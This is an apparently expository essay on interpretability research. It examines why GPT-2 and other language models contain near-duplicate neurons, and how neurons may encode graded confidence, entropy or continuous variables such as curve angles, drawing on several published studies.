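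Two neurons can share a label without being near-duplicates. If the label "this token is *an*" explains 90 per cent of the variance of each neuron, and both fire more on that token, their correlation is at least 0.8. If it explains only 50 per cent, the correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Gurnee and colleagues plot examples that look very similar, but they don't report how many pairs within one model have highly correlated activations, so it is unclear how common near-duplicates are.

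The 105 neurons are a special case because a position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The network's state at the beginning-of-sequence token is therefore the same for every text, and each neuron has only one possible activation there. Two neurons can both fire on this token and have little else in common, because firing there only requires input weights with a large component along one particular vector. The cross-model correlations exclude beginning-of-sequence tokens, so firing on them can't be what makes a neuron universal.

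The word neurons give better evidence that some near-duplicates differ. A common word often has four tokens in GPT-2, depending on whether it starts with a capital and whether a space precedes it. Gurnee and colleagues compared responses to a token when it was a whole word, when it began a longer word (as "an" does in "anagram") and when it came later in one (as in "gigantism"). Some duplicates responded to these variants in the same way as each other, while others did not. Neurons that differ in this way could help the model distinguish the article "an" from the same letters in a longer word. The researchers suggest that such neurons extend the embedding, the vector that first represents each token in the model.

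Gurnee and colleagues offer five explanations for the apparent duplication: weight decay, dropout, leftovers from earlier in training, hidden differences on rare features, and ensembling. As a single check on all five, they found the neuron with the most similar input weights to each neuron and, separately, the one with the most similar output weights. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Very few neurons were literal duplicates, which they take to favour hidden differences and ensembling. Universal neurons resembled their nearest neighbours much more than other neurons resembled theirs, so duplication may be rare in the rest of the network.

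### Weight decay

The classical form of weight decay is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Spreading a computation over several neurons lowers the penalty on the output weights, because the sum of squares is smaller for two weights of 1 than for one weight of 2. But every extra neuron also needs input weights, which add to the penalty, so L2 weight decay doesn't necessarily favor spreading.

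For a ReLU neuron, the effects cancel exactly. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply the input weights and bias by α and divide the output weights by α without changing what the neuron does. Ignoring the bias, which is a single number, the penalty becomes

α²·|w_in|² + |w_out|²/α²

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, where it is 2·|w_in|·|w_out|. *PathProx* (2022) proves that at any minimum of the penalised loss, the input and output weights of such a unit have equal norms. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) uses the related result that penalising all the squared weights of a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to fixing the size of each neuron's input weights and penalising the absolute size of its output weights.

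The neuron can be replaced with k copies that each supply 1/k of its output, made by dividing every input weight, bias and output weight by √k. Each copy then has an L2 penalty of 2·|w_in|·|w_out|/k, so the total is still 2·|w_in|·|w_out|. For example, a neuron whose input and output weights both have norm 2 has a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Four copies with norms of 1 have a penalty of 2 each, which is also 8 in total. The L2 penalty therefore neither encourages nor discourages copies.

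This holds only if the copies' output weights point in the same direction. Suppose two copies have the same input weights, but their output weights are equally long and at right angles. Merging the copies adds their output vectors, and the norm of the sum is 1.41 times the norm of each, compared with 2 times for the separate norms added together. After rebalancing, the merged neuron's penalty is about 30 per cent lower than the two copies' combined penalty.

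GPT-2 uses GELU, for which rescaling changes the function. The table compares one GELU neuron with four copies whose input weights, biases and output weights are all half as large. With ReLU, the two columns would be identical.

| w_in · x + b, original neuron | One GELU neuron | Four half-size copies, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| −1 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
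| −2 | −0.05 | −0.32 |
| −4 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

The copies closely match the original neuron when it fires strongly, but they are less able to keep their output near zero, which matters for a neuron that should be inactive on almost every token. To reproduce a GELU neuron exactly, k copies must each keep the full input weights and bias and divide only the output weights by k. The weight penalty is then k·|w_in|² + |w_out|²/k. If the original input and output norms were equal, the penalty for two such copies is 25 per cent higher than for one neuron. It is lower only if the original output norm was more than √2 times the input norm.

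Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. With decoupled weight decay, each step also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction, bypassing Adam's division. Training then no longer minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty, so comparing total penalties doesn't show which arrangement it favours. A rough argument suggests it might favour copies. In the ReLU example, a half-size copy receives gradients half as large, but Adam's division removes that difference. Loss gradients therefore move the copy's weights about as much as the full-size neuron's, while decay removes only half as much from them. This argument ignores gradient noise, so it is only a reason to test the idea.

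The Stanford CRFM models probably used decoupled decay, since their training code builds on Hugging Face's library, whose standard trainer applies it. An example log from Stanford NLP for that code shows Adam with a decay of 0.1. Even so, weight decay is a weak explanation for the near-duplicates. If it had split neurons into copies, the copies' weights should be nearly parallel, and such pairs are very rare. Universal neurons also have large weights, which is unexpected if decay has spread each feature across several neurons with small weights. A direct test would compare models that differ only in the strength of their weight decay.

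### Dropout

When dropout acts on neurons, a network that depends on one neuron for a feature will sometimes lose it. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, worked out this incentive for a network with one output, a squared-error loss and dropout on its last hidden layer. If p is the probability of keeping a neuron and n is the number of training examples, the expected loss is the ordinary loss plus

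(1 − p)/(2np) · sum over examples and neurons of (the neuron's contribution to the output)²

A single neuron that contributes c adds c² to the sum. If k copies contribute c/k each, they add k·(c/k)² = c²/k, so ten copies add a tenth as much as the single neuron. Unlike an L2 penalty on ReLU neurons, this form of dropout therefore favors copies. Zhang and Xu also trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and found that dropout made the input weights gather in a few directions, even from starting weights that don't lead to such clusters in ordinary training.

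However, Gurnee and colleagues point out that the dropout in their GPT-2 models acts on the output of the MLP layer, not on the neurons' activations. The layer first sums the contributions of all its neurons, and dropout then deletes random entries of the resulting vector before it is added to the residual stream. If two copies share an activation a and have output weights u and v, they contribute a·(u + v) to this vector, and deleting an entry removes both copies' contributions to it. A single neuron with output weights u + v would be equally robust to this dropout, so this kind of dropout does not favor copies.

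A comparison between models also suggests that dropout isn't the main cause. Both GPT-2 sizes were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, and Pythia-160M was trained with none. Yet GPT-2 medium has nearly the same distribution of cross-model correlations as Pythia-160M, while GPT-2 small is the outlier and has the neurons whose weights are most similar to one another. The models also differ in other respects, such as their training data, so the comparison isn't controlled, but dropout looks like the least promising of the five explanations.

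### Leftovers from earlier in training

Some duplicates may have been useful earlier in training and then never separated. Work on smaller networks makes this plausible. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes how the neurons in a layer often form a few groups with similar outputs early in training, and how the number of groups grows as the network learns finer distinctions. In one example, a network with 100 hidden neurons learns a simple function made of straight segments, and its neurons line up in more and more directions.

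The loss does little to separate such neurons. Suppose a network has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and one neuron is then split into two. Each keeps the original's input weights, and their output weights add up to the original's. According to Xu and colleagues, the gradient of the wider network is also zero, so training could remain there. But the split can also turn a minimum into a saddle point, where the loss decreases in some direction, so a redundant pair is not necessarily permanent.

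How far this carries over to GPT-2 is uncertain. The grouping is strongest when training starts from unusually small weights or uses dropout on hidden neurons. Neurons that never separated should also have nearly parallel input weights, but very few neurons in GPT-2 have them.

Weight decay makes it unlikely that the duplicates are useless. The Stanford NLP log lists a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay of 0.1, which with decoupled decay would shrink each weight by 0.006 per cent per step. Without gradient updates to offset this decay, 100,000 steps at that rate would reduce a neuron's weights to about a quarter of 1 per cent of their size. The learning rate normally falls during training, so the real decline would be slower, but a useless neuron still shouldn't keep the large weights that universal neurons have. Two neurons could, however, share useful work that one could do alone, because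 training would then maintain the weights of both.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) followed the five small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 per cent at 100,000 steps to 5.7 per cent at 300,000, and more than 80 per cent of them remained universal from one checkpoint to the next. The rise suggests that universal neurons are not mostly leftovers, since one would expect the number of leftovers to fall. But the first checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training, and the study did not count duplicates, so it provides little evidence about how duplicates arise.

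They also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions considerably, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. If so, a GPT-2 model could lose about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons almost without effect, which is hard to believe, and the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it. The damage from removing the universal neurons does suggest that they are useful as a group, but a set of near-duplicates could still include a neuron that does nothing useful alongside a working neuron for the same word.

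### Hidden differences and ensembling

Both remaining explanations assume that the neurons are not true copies. If the neurons have hidden differences, each responds to the common feature and also to rarer features of its own. Two neurons for "an" might fire together on that word, while one also fires on a rare surname and the other on a chemical term. One neuron with larger output weights couldn't replace them without losing the distinction between the surname and the chemical term.

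Two neurons with such differences can easily be highly correlated over ordinary text. Suppose both fire equally strongly on a word that makes up one token in 1,000, and each fires just as strongly on its own rare feature, which occurs once in 100,000 tokens. Their correlation is about 0.99. Using more text would not lower it, although 100 million tokens would contain about 1,000 examples of each rare feature.

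The duplicates that respond differently to variants of a word are evidence of real differences, but not quite the kind this explanation describes. Gurnee and colleagues have in mind neurons that are polysemantic with different sets of rare features, while "an" as a word and "an" as a syllable are closely related. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a 2025 study, gives a similar warning about vision models. Zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar concepts, but a network that has to distinguish the two animals may use the neurons for them quite differently.

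Ensembling neurons reduces error only if their errors are partly independent, so exact copies would gain nothing from it. Gurnee and colleagues' main evidence for ensembling is that some sets of tokens, such as years, have several neurons that raise their probability and several that lower it. They think the model combines these neurons into a more robust estimate of whether a year comes next. They did not measure whether the neurons' errors are independent or whether the combined estimate is better than a single neuron's.

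The rarity of literal duplicates counts against any explanation that requires exact copies, but it doesn't distinguish hidden differences from ensembling. Under both explanations, two neurons should have input weights f + r₁ and f + r₂, where f is shared and the remainders r₁ and r₂ differ. If the remainders are as long as f and at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine similarity is 0.5, even though both neurons respond equally to f. The cosine measures how large the remainders are, but not whether they detect rare features or are only imperfections that averaging reduces.

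The explanations also overlap, because a neuron's errors may come from interference by other features. If one of two neurons for "an" also fires on a rare surname, that response is an error when a later layer uses the neuron to detect the article, but another layer could use it to detect the surname. The two neurons could therefore form an ensemble for "an" while encoding different rare features. Their roles depend on whether the rest of the network uses the difference between them.

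The weight comparison is also limited because the cosine doesn't take into account the bias or the length of the weight vectors. Two neurons whose input weights point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, but if their biases differ, one may fire when a feature is only weakly present and the other only when it is strongly present.

### Larger models and later work

No published experiment appears to have tested the five explanations against each other in GPT-2 or a larger model. One obstacle is the computation required, because the number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, a 2025 study of models whose weights are stored with fewer bits, restricted its analysis of redundant neurons to two models for this reason. Other recent work gives indirect evidence.

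*Distributed Specialization*, a 2025 study, compared neurons that matter for rare tokens with random groups of neurons in Pythia models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion. It estimated the effective dimension of each group's activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, and divided this by the number of neurons. A group of exact copies would score close to zero. The rare-token neurons scored between 0.72 and 0.81, and the random groups between 0.82 and 0.90. The rare-token neurons vary together somewhat more than random neurons do, but they are far from exact copies.

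In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 100 prompts, the researchers turned off the other MLP neurons in those layers, except for four that affect a wide range of text, and then removed every combination of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

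| Neurons of the group left active | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, yet the other five can replace it almost completely. Removing it together with the layer-5 neuron raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing the layer-12 neuron as well raises it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The experiment shows that the group tolerates losses. Although this resembles ensembling, the experiment doesn't show that the neurons have independent errors or that combining them improves accuracy. The six neurons are in different layers, so one larger neuron couldn't simply replace them. The researchers selected them for their joint influence rather than for similar activations. Not all groups are this redundant. In one that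 copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Researchers could use existing checkpoints from Stanford CRFM to test directly whether near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 begin as copies and drift apart or start out different and converge. Saphra, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) have since released the PolyPythias, 45 additional training runs of Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers could use these runs and their roughly 7,000 checkpoints to check whether the same duplicates form in every run and whether duplicates are rarer in larger models.

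## Graded encoding: strength and confidence

If the dozen French neurons differ mainly in how much evidence each needs before it fires, their combined activity gives later layers a graded signal, not just whether the text is French. In that case the neurons are neither copies of one another nor detectors of separate features, and it matters what the graded signal measures.

### Strength, probability and certainty

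A curve neuron in an image classifier could track either the strength of a curve or the probability that a curve is present. A faint grey arc on white paper has little contrast but is clearly a curve. A thick black line that disappears behind a tree trunk has plenty of contrast, but it could be part of a curve or of a bent stick. A neuron that tracks strength should fire more on the black line, while one that tracks probability should fire more on the grey arc.

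A neuron could also track a combination of strength and confidence, such as expected strength. A curve that is certainly present with a contrast of 0.2 would then produce the same activation as a curve with a contrast of 0.4 that has a 50% chance of being present. A later layer might need to distinguish these cases, but it couldn't do so from this activation alone.

Some features hardly vary in strength. A review can be mildly or extremely positive, but a sentence is usually either in French or not. If a neuron activates to different degrees on French text, the differences more likely reflect the amount of evidence that the text is French, or perhaps the share of the passage that is in French.

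A language model also has a degree of certainty about its next token. After "Il était une", the French for "once upon a", a model can be sure both that the text is French and that the next word is "fois". After "Je voudrais un" ("I would like a"), it can be just as sure about the language and have little idea what comes next. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted distribution:

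H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when every token is equally likely. It describes the whole prediction, so a neuron can control entropy without detecting any particular feature of the text.

### Why evidence adds up in log-odds

Suppose a model has two cues to whether a passage is French. An accented letter is four times as likely in a French passage as in any other, and a mention of Paris is three times as likely. If the cues are independent within French passages and within other passages, these likelihood ratios multiply, so both cues together are 12 times as likely in a French passage. If one passage in a hundred is French, the odds that a passage is French are 1 to 99 before looking at the cues and 12 to 99 after finding both, which is a probability of 12/111, or about 11 per cent.

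A neuron adds its weighted inputs and can't multiply them directly, but logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the two cues contribute about 1.4 and 1.1, and the prior odds contribute −4.6. Their sum, −2.1, is the log-odds of French, ln(p/(1−p)), and corresponds to a probability p of 11 per cent. A neuron with weights of 1.4 and 1.1 on the cues and a bias of −4.6 would compute this sum before its nonlinearity. Probabilities don't add in this way. The accent alone would raise the probability of French to about 4 per cent and the mention of Paris alone to about 3 per cent, but together they raise it to 11 per cent.

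With these weights, a ReLU neuron outputs zero until the log-odds rise above zero, meaning French is more likely than not. Raising the bias by 2.2 would lower the probability at which the neuron starts to fire to 10 per cent, and lowering it by 2.2 would raise that probability to 90 per cent. A rare feature has low prior odds, so its neuron needs a strongly negative bias. The universal neurons in GPT-2 have such biases, although that doesn't show that their activations are log-odds.

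Real cues are rarely independent. If accents and mentions of Paris always occurred together, the second cue would add nothing, and a neuron that counted both in full would overstate the evidence. Training can correct for this by making the weights smaller, so the cues don't need to be independent for the argument to hold, but their evidence must combine roughly as a weighted sum.

### Why one graded neuron may not be enough

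A single neuron can encode a feature's strength or the network's confidence in it, because its activation is a number rather than a yes or no. Graded encoding alone therefore doesn't explain why a network would use several neurons for the same feature.

One reason is that later layers may need a nonlinear function of the grade. Suppose x is the amount of evidence for a feature, and the network should respond in proportion to x up to 1 and no further. For x ≥ 0, two ReLU neurons can produce this response:

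min(x, 1) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both neurons have the same input weights, but their biases are 0 and −1 and their output weights point in opposite directions. Above x = 1, any further increases in their outputs therefore cancel. The table shows what they add to the residual stream along the output direction, and what remains if one is missing.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Both neurons | Without the ReLU(x) neuron | Without the ReLU(x − 1) neuron |
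|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

If x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3, the correlation between the two activations is 0.96. Someone who compared only activations or input weights would think the neurons were near-duplicates, but neither can replace the other. If one were removed, increasing the other's output weights wouldn't make up for the loss, because the remaining neuron's output would keep growing with x above 1. A single neuron can also produce the cap, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but unlike the pair, it doesn't give zero when x is negative.

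The pair also shows that measuring redundancy by information can miss what a neuron contributes. The other neuron adds no information about x once the activation of the ReLU(x) neuron is known, but the layer only sums its neurons' outputs, and the sum can't produce the cap at 1 without a neuron that bends there. A later layer could compute the cap instead, but it would need such a neuron of its own.

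Evidence that a text is Python code is a plausible case. The word "for" alone should count for little, since it is also common in English. After an import statement, several function definitions and a page of indented lines, one more "for" should change nothing. The model therefore benefits from a threshold, below which it ignores the evidence, and from saturation, above which more evidence has no effect. Two ReLU neurons provide both. If x is the log-odds of Python, the function

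[ReLU(x + 2.2) − ReLU(x − 2.2)] / 4.4

is zero below a probability of about 10 per cent, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 above about 90 per cent. It is never more than about 0.1 away from the true probability. The two neurons thus convert a quantity that is easy to accumulate into one that later layers can use as a probability. More neurons with intermediate thresholds would make the approximation closer, with one neuron for each change of slope.

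This shows only that networks could use staggered thresholds. If staggered thresholds were common, many pairs of neurons should have almost parallel input weights. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found very few pairs with nearly the same weights. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which neurons differ only in their thresholds. Neurons that share a graded quantity but also respond to other things would be harder to find.

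### Neurons that suppress likely tokens

The last layers of a language model offer better evidence about confidence because their effect on the prediction is easier to calculate. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the final residual stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying W_U by a neuron's output weights therefore shows roughly which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses.

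Gurnee and colleagues found three common types of neuron in GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network until near the end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. This change with depth was nearly the same in all five GPT-2 medium models and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

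The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that makes years less likely, for instance, tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think it fires when a year is plausible but not certain.

A made-up example shows why this could help. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a year, and that in certain contexts the earlier layers give a year a probability of 60 per cent when the true frequency is 30 per cent. A neuron that fires in these contexts and lowers the log-odds of a year by about 1.25 would correct the prediction. A year would still be 300 times as common as usual when the neuron fires, so the suppression could look like a mistake to someone who considered only when the neuron fires and what it suppresses.

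Groups of prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens are the main evidence for the hypothesis that neurons form ensembles. Gurnee and colleagues think that combining the neurons' estimates makes the result more robust and better calibrated. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time. Under this hypothesis, each neuron encodes a degree of confidence, and averaging across neurons reduces the errors, as the variance formula for averaged neurons describes.

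The same observations fit other explanations. Each neuron might respond to a different cue, such as the word "in" or a preceding month, and contribute that cue's log-likelihood ratio. The group would then be adding up different evidence, not averaging estimates of the same thing. Or a prediction neuron and a later suppression neuron might act like the pair that computes min(x, 1), with the later neuron cancelling the excess when the evidence is strong. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what drives each neuron and how the neurons' errors are related, as well as which tokens they affect.

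### Entropy neurons

Some neurons change how confident a model is without favouring any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues looked at neurons with large weights, because weight decay would shrink the weights of useless neurons. One neuron in the last layer of their GPT-2 medium reference model had the 15th largest weights in the network, but its direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing, even though a neuron in the last layer can only influence the prediction.

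Its influence comes from the final layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation before the unembedding. A neuron can write a long vector in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero. This increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides the rest of the residual stream by a larger number and the logits move closer together.

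Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The tokens keep their order, but the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.64 to 1.20 bits. This resembles raising the temperature, the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied.

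When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at a range of values, higher activations increased the normalisation scale and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They named it an entropy neuron. In the layer before it, they found a neuron with nearly opposite output weights (cosine −0.886) that reduced the entropy. They cautioned that fixing a neuron at artificial values doesn't show that the model normally uses it to express uncertainty. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. This may be because the residual stream already pointed the opposite way along the ignored direction, so the neuron shortened the vector.

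In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They set each neuron to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm scale held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons they differed considerably, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small part of the total.

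Stolfo and colleagues also found that the unembedding almost erases about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into this subspace. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism occurs across model families and sizes.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. For example, suppose the neuron reduces the probability of the model's top token from 99 to 95 per cent and raises that of another token from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, so it rises by about 0.04 if the top token is correct and falls by about 1.6 if the other token is. The neuron therefore lowers the average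 loss if the second case happens more than about once in 40 times.

Repeated text is a good test of hedging because a model becomes very confident once it detects the repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. During the second copy, they capped individual entropy neurons at their average activation from the first. Capping the strongest neuron reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent, while capping two others slightly increased it. The strongest neuron's activation dropped when the researchers disabled the attention heads that detect repetition, which is good evidence that the model raises this activation in response to repetition.

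All six neurons have the same label and write into the same small subspace, but they evidently do not all have the same function, because in repeated text some raise the entropy and others lower it. Counting them as six "uncertainty" neurons would miss this difference.

The same work describes a second way to adjust confidence, through what Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall distribution of tokens in the training data, which is the best guess when the context provides little information. One such neuron in Pythia-410M moves the prediction closer to this distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the model otherwise gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency justifies.

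### What a weak activation means

Entropy neurons adjust how certain a prediction is. For a feature of the input, such as "this text is French", a simpler test for graded confidence is whether the feature is present more often when the activation is higher.

Researchers did this in 2023 for latents of a sparse autoencoder they had trained on a one-layer language model. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 25 per cent of the tokens that barely activate the latent and 98 per cent of those with an activation above 5. The natural log-odds of Arabic script rise from about −6.6 for a random token to −1.1 for a weak activation and 3.9 for a strong one. Even a weak activation is therefore considerable evidence of Arabic script, although three-quarters of weakly activating tokens are not in Arabic script.

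This looks like a code for probability, but almost any imperfect detector would produce it. Suppose a detector's activation is μ when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, plus a normally distributed error with variance σ² in both cases. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an activation a is then

(μ/σ²) · (a − μ/2)

which is a straight line in a. With μ = 4, σ = 1 and prior odds of 1 to 99, an activation of 3 implies a probability of about 36 per cent, and an activation of 4 about 97 per cent. Nobody designed the detector to express confidence, yet its activation is a linear function of the log-odds. A rising curve therefore shows that later layers could read confidence from the activation, but not that the network encodes confidence separately from strength.

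A weak activation can also have other causes. The label may be too strict. The same autoencoder had a latent for DNA sequences, and the automatic test for DNA often disagreed with it at low activations. In nearly all the disagreements shown, the latent had correctly detected DNA that the test missed, for example because the letters were separated by spaces. The activation may also be interference from another feature, or the latent's direction may be slightly off. A zero activation doesn't always mean the feature is absent. The Arabic latent failed to fire on several examples of the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead.

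These results are about latents, and weak activations are probably harder to interpret in the network's own neurons. The neuron in this model whose activations best matched those of the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of its examples. A moderate activation of such a neuron could mean "possibly Arabic" or "certainly Korean". Showing that a neuron encodes French in a graded way therefore requires testing it on whatever else it responds to, as well as on French and English text.

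### A signal for correct answers

A model's certainty about its next token can differ from the probability that what it says is true. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a representation of correctness in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Its main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The researchers gave each model the questions with correct and incorrect answers, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

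AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97. On TruthfulQA, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes" gave an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for a simple classifier based on the model's internal activations. On three datasets of ordinary questions, the two methods were about equally good. The gap appears where models confidently repeat misconceptions, so internal activations are not always more reliable than the model's own answers.

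Cho and colleagues also asked whether any single latent encodes confidence. In a public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, 307 correlated significantly with correctness. The best one explained less than 6 per cent of the variance, whereas linear probes explained more than 35 per cent. They conclude that confidence is spread across many latents.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the latents came from layer 6 and the best probe for GPT-2 came from layer 11. The probe's AUC rose from 0.70 halfway through the network to 0.77 at the end. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to about 13 per cent of the variance. This conversion is rough, since it gives about 22 per cent at the end of the network, well below the reported 35. But it suggests that at the same layer a probe would explain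 perhaps two or three times as much variance as the best latent, rather than six times. A probe can also combine 768 coordinates and learn from labels, so some combination would probably beat the best single latent.

The result is therefore evidence that the signal is distributed, though weaker evidence than the two percentages suggest. We can also infer little from it about how many neurons carry the signal, because both the latents and the probes read the residual stream rather than MLP neuron activations. Even if a quantity lies along one direction of the residual stream, many neurons can write to that direction.

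A steering experiment comes closer to showing a graded effect. Cho and colleagues added different multiples of the probe's direction to the residual stream while Qwen2-7B answered questions. The error rate was 56 per cent without any change, 61 per cent at the most negative multiple and 52 per cent at the most positive, with a steady trend in between. Random directions had almost no effect. The amount of this direction in the residual stream therefore modestly affects how often the model is right.

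Even so, the direction may not represent a degree of confidence. The labels were only "correct" and "incorrect", so the probe learned to separate two groups, and nobody checked whether answers with intermediate scores were correct about half the time. Confidence may also not be a single quantity. Probes trained on TruthfulQA did poorly on other datasets, and the direction for correctness on one of those datasets was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. Confidence is hard to use for testing graded encoding because researchers have no independent measure of how confident a model should be, whereas they can directly measure the angle of a curve in an image.

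## Groups of neurons that encode a continuous variable

To distinguish many values of a continuous variable, such as an angle, a temperature or a date, a network can use a group of neurons that each respond most strongly to a different value. Someone who looked one at a time at neurons that encode the angle of a curve might label them all "curve" and mistake them for copies, although the group encodes the angle through the differences between them.

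### Tuning curves and population codes

A tuning curve, an idea from neuroscience, is a neuron's response as a function of a continuous variable. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1968 that many cells in the visual cortex of monkeys respond most to a line at one orientation, and less as the line turns away from it. In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and co-authors described cells in the motor cortex that fire most when a monkey reaches in a preferred direction. Each cell also fires for many other directions, so one cell's firing isn't enough to determine where the arm is going. But if one draws an arrow in each cell's preferred direction, with a length that depends on how strongly the cell fires, the sum of the arrows points roughly in the direction of the movement. This way of encoding a value in the joint activity of a group of neurons is called a population code.

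Researchers later applied the same methods to artificial networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, for example, tested units of the image classifier AlexNet with the 362 shapes that two neuroscientists had used in a 2001 study of the brain.

Suppose two neurons respond to a curve of strength s and angle θ with activations

a₁ = s·cos(θ)

a₂ = s·cos(θ − 90°) = s·sin(θ)

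A curve of strength 1 at 30° gives 0.87 and 0.50. These two numbers fix both unknowns, since s = √(a₁² + a₂²) = 1, and 30° is the only angle with this cosine and this sine. The first activation alone fits many different curves:

| Curve | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 at 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Strength 1 at −30° | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| Strength 0.87 at 0° | 0.87 | 0 |
| Strength 1.73 at 60° | 0.87 | 1.50 |

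Both neurons fire at 30° and would be labeled "curve", but removing either one would destroy the information about the angle. Neurons with overlapping responses are therefore not necessarily redundant.

ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, so covering the whole circle takes four of them, with preferred angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Three evenly spaced neurons are not enough, because only one would fire between −30° and 30°, and a weak response could again mean either a weak curve or one turned away from the neuron's preferred angle.

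Further neurons of this kind add much less. Without the ReLU, a neuron that prefers 45° has the activation 0.71·(a₁ + a₂). Since this can be calculated from the first two neurons, the third could only help by averaging out errors. In a larger group, some neurons would also look like near-duplicates. For example, two cosine-shaped neurons that prefer angles 20° apart have a correlation of 0.94 if all angles are equally common and the strength is constant.

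Neurons with narrower tuning curves are more useful because they can distinguish two crossing curves from a single curve. Suppose an image contains two crossing curves of strength 1, at 0° and 90°, and the responses to them add up. The two cosine neurons then both have an activation of 1, as they would for a single curve of strength 1.41 at 45°. A set of narrowly tuned neurons would show two separate peaks of activity for the crossing curves and one peak for the single curve.

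### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

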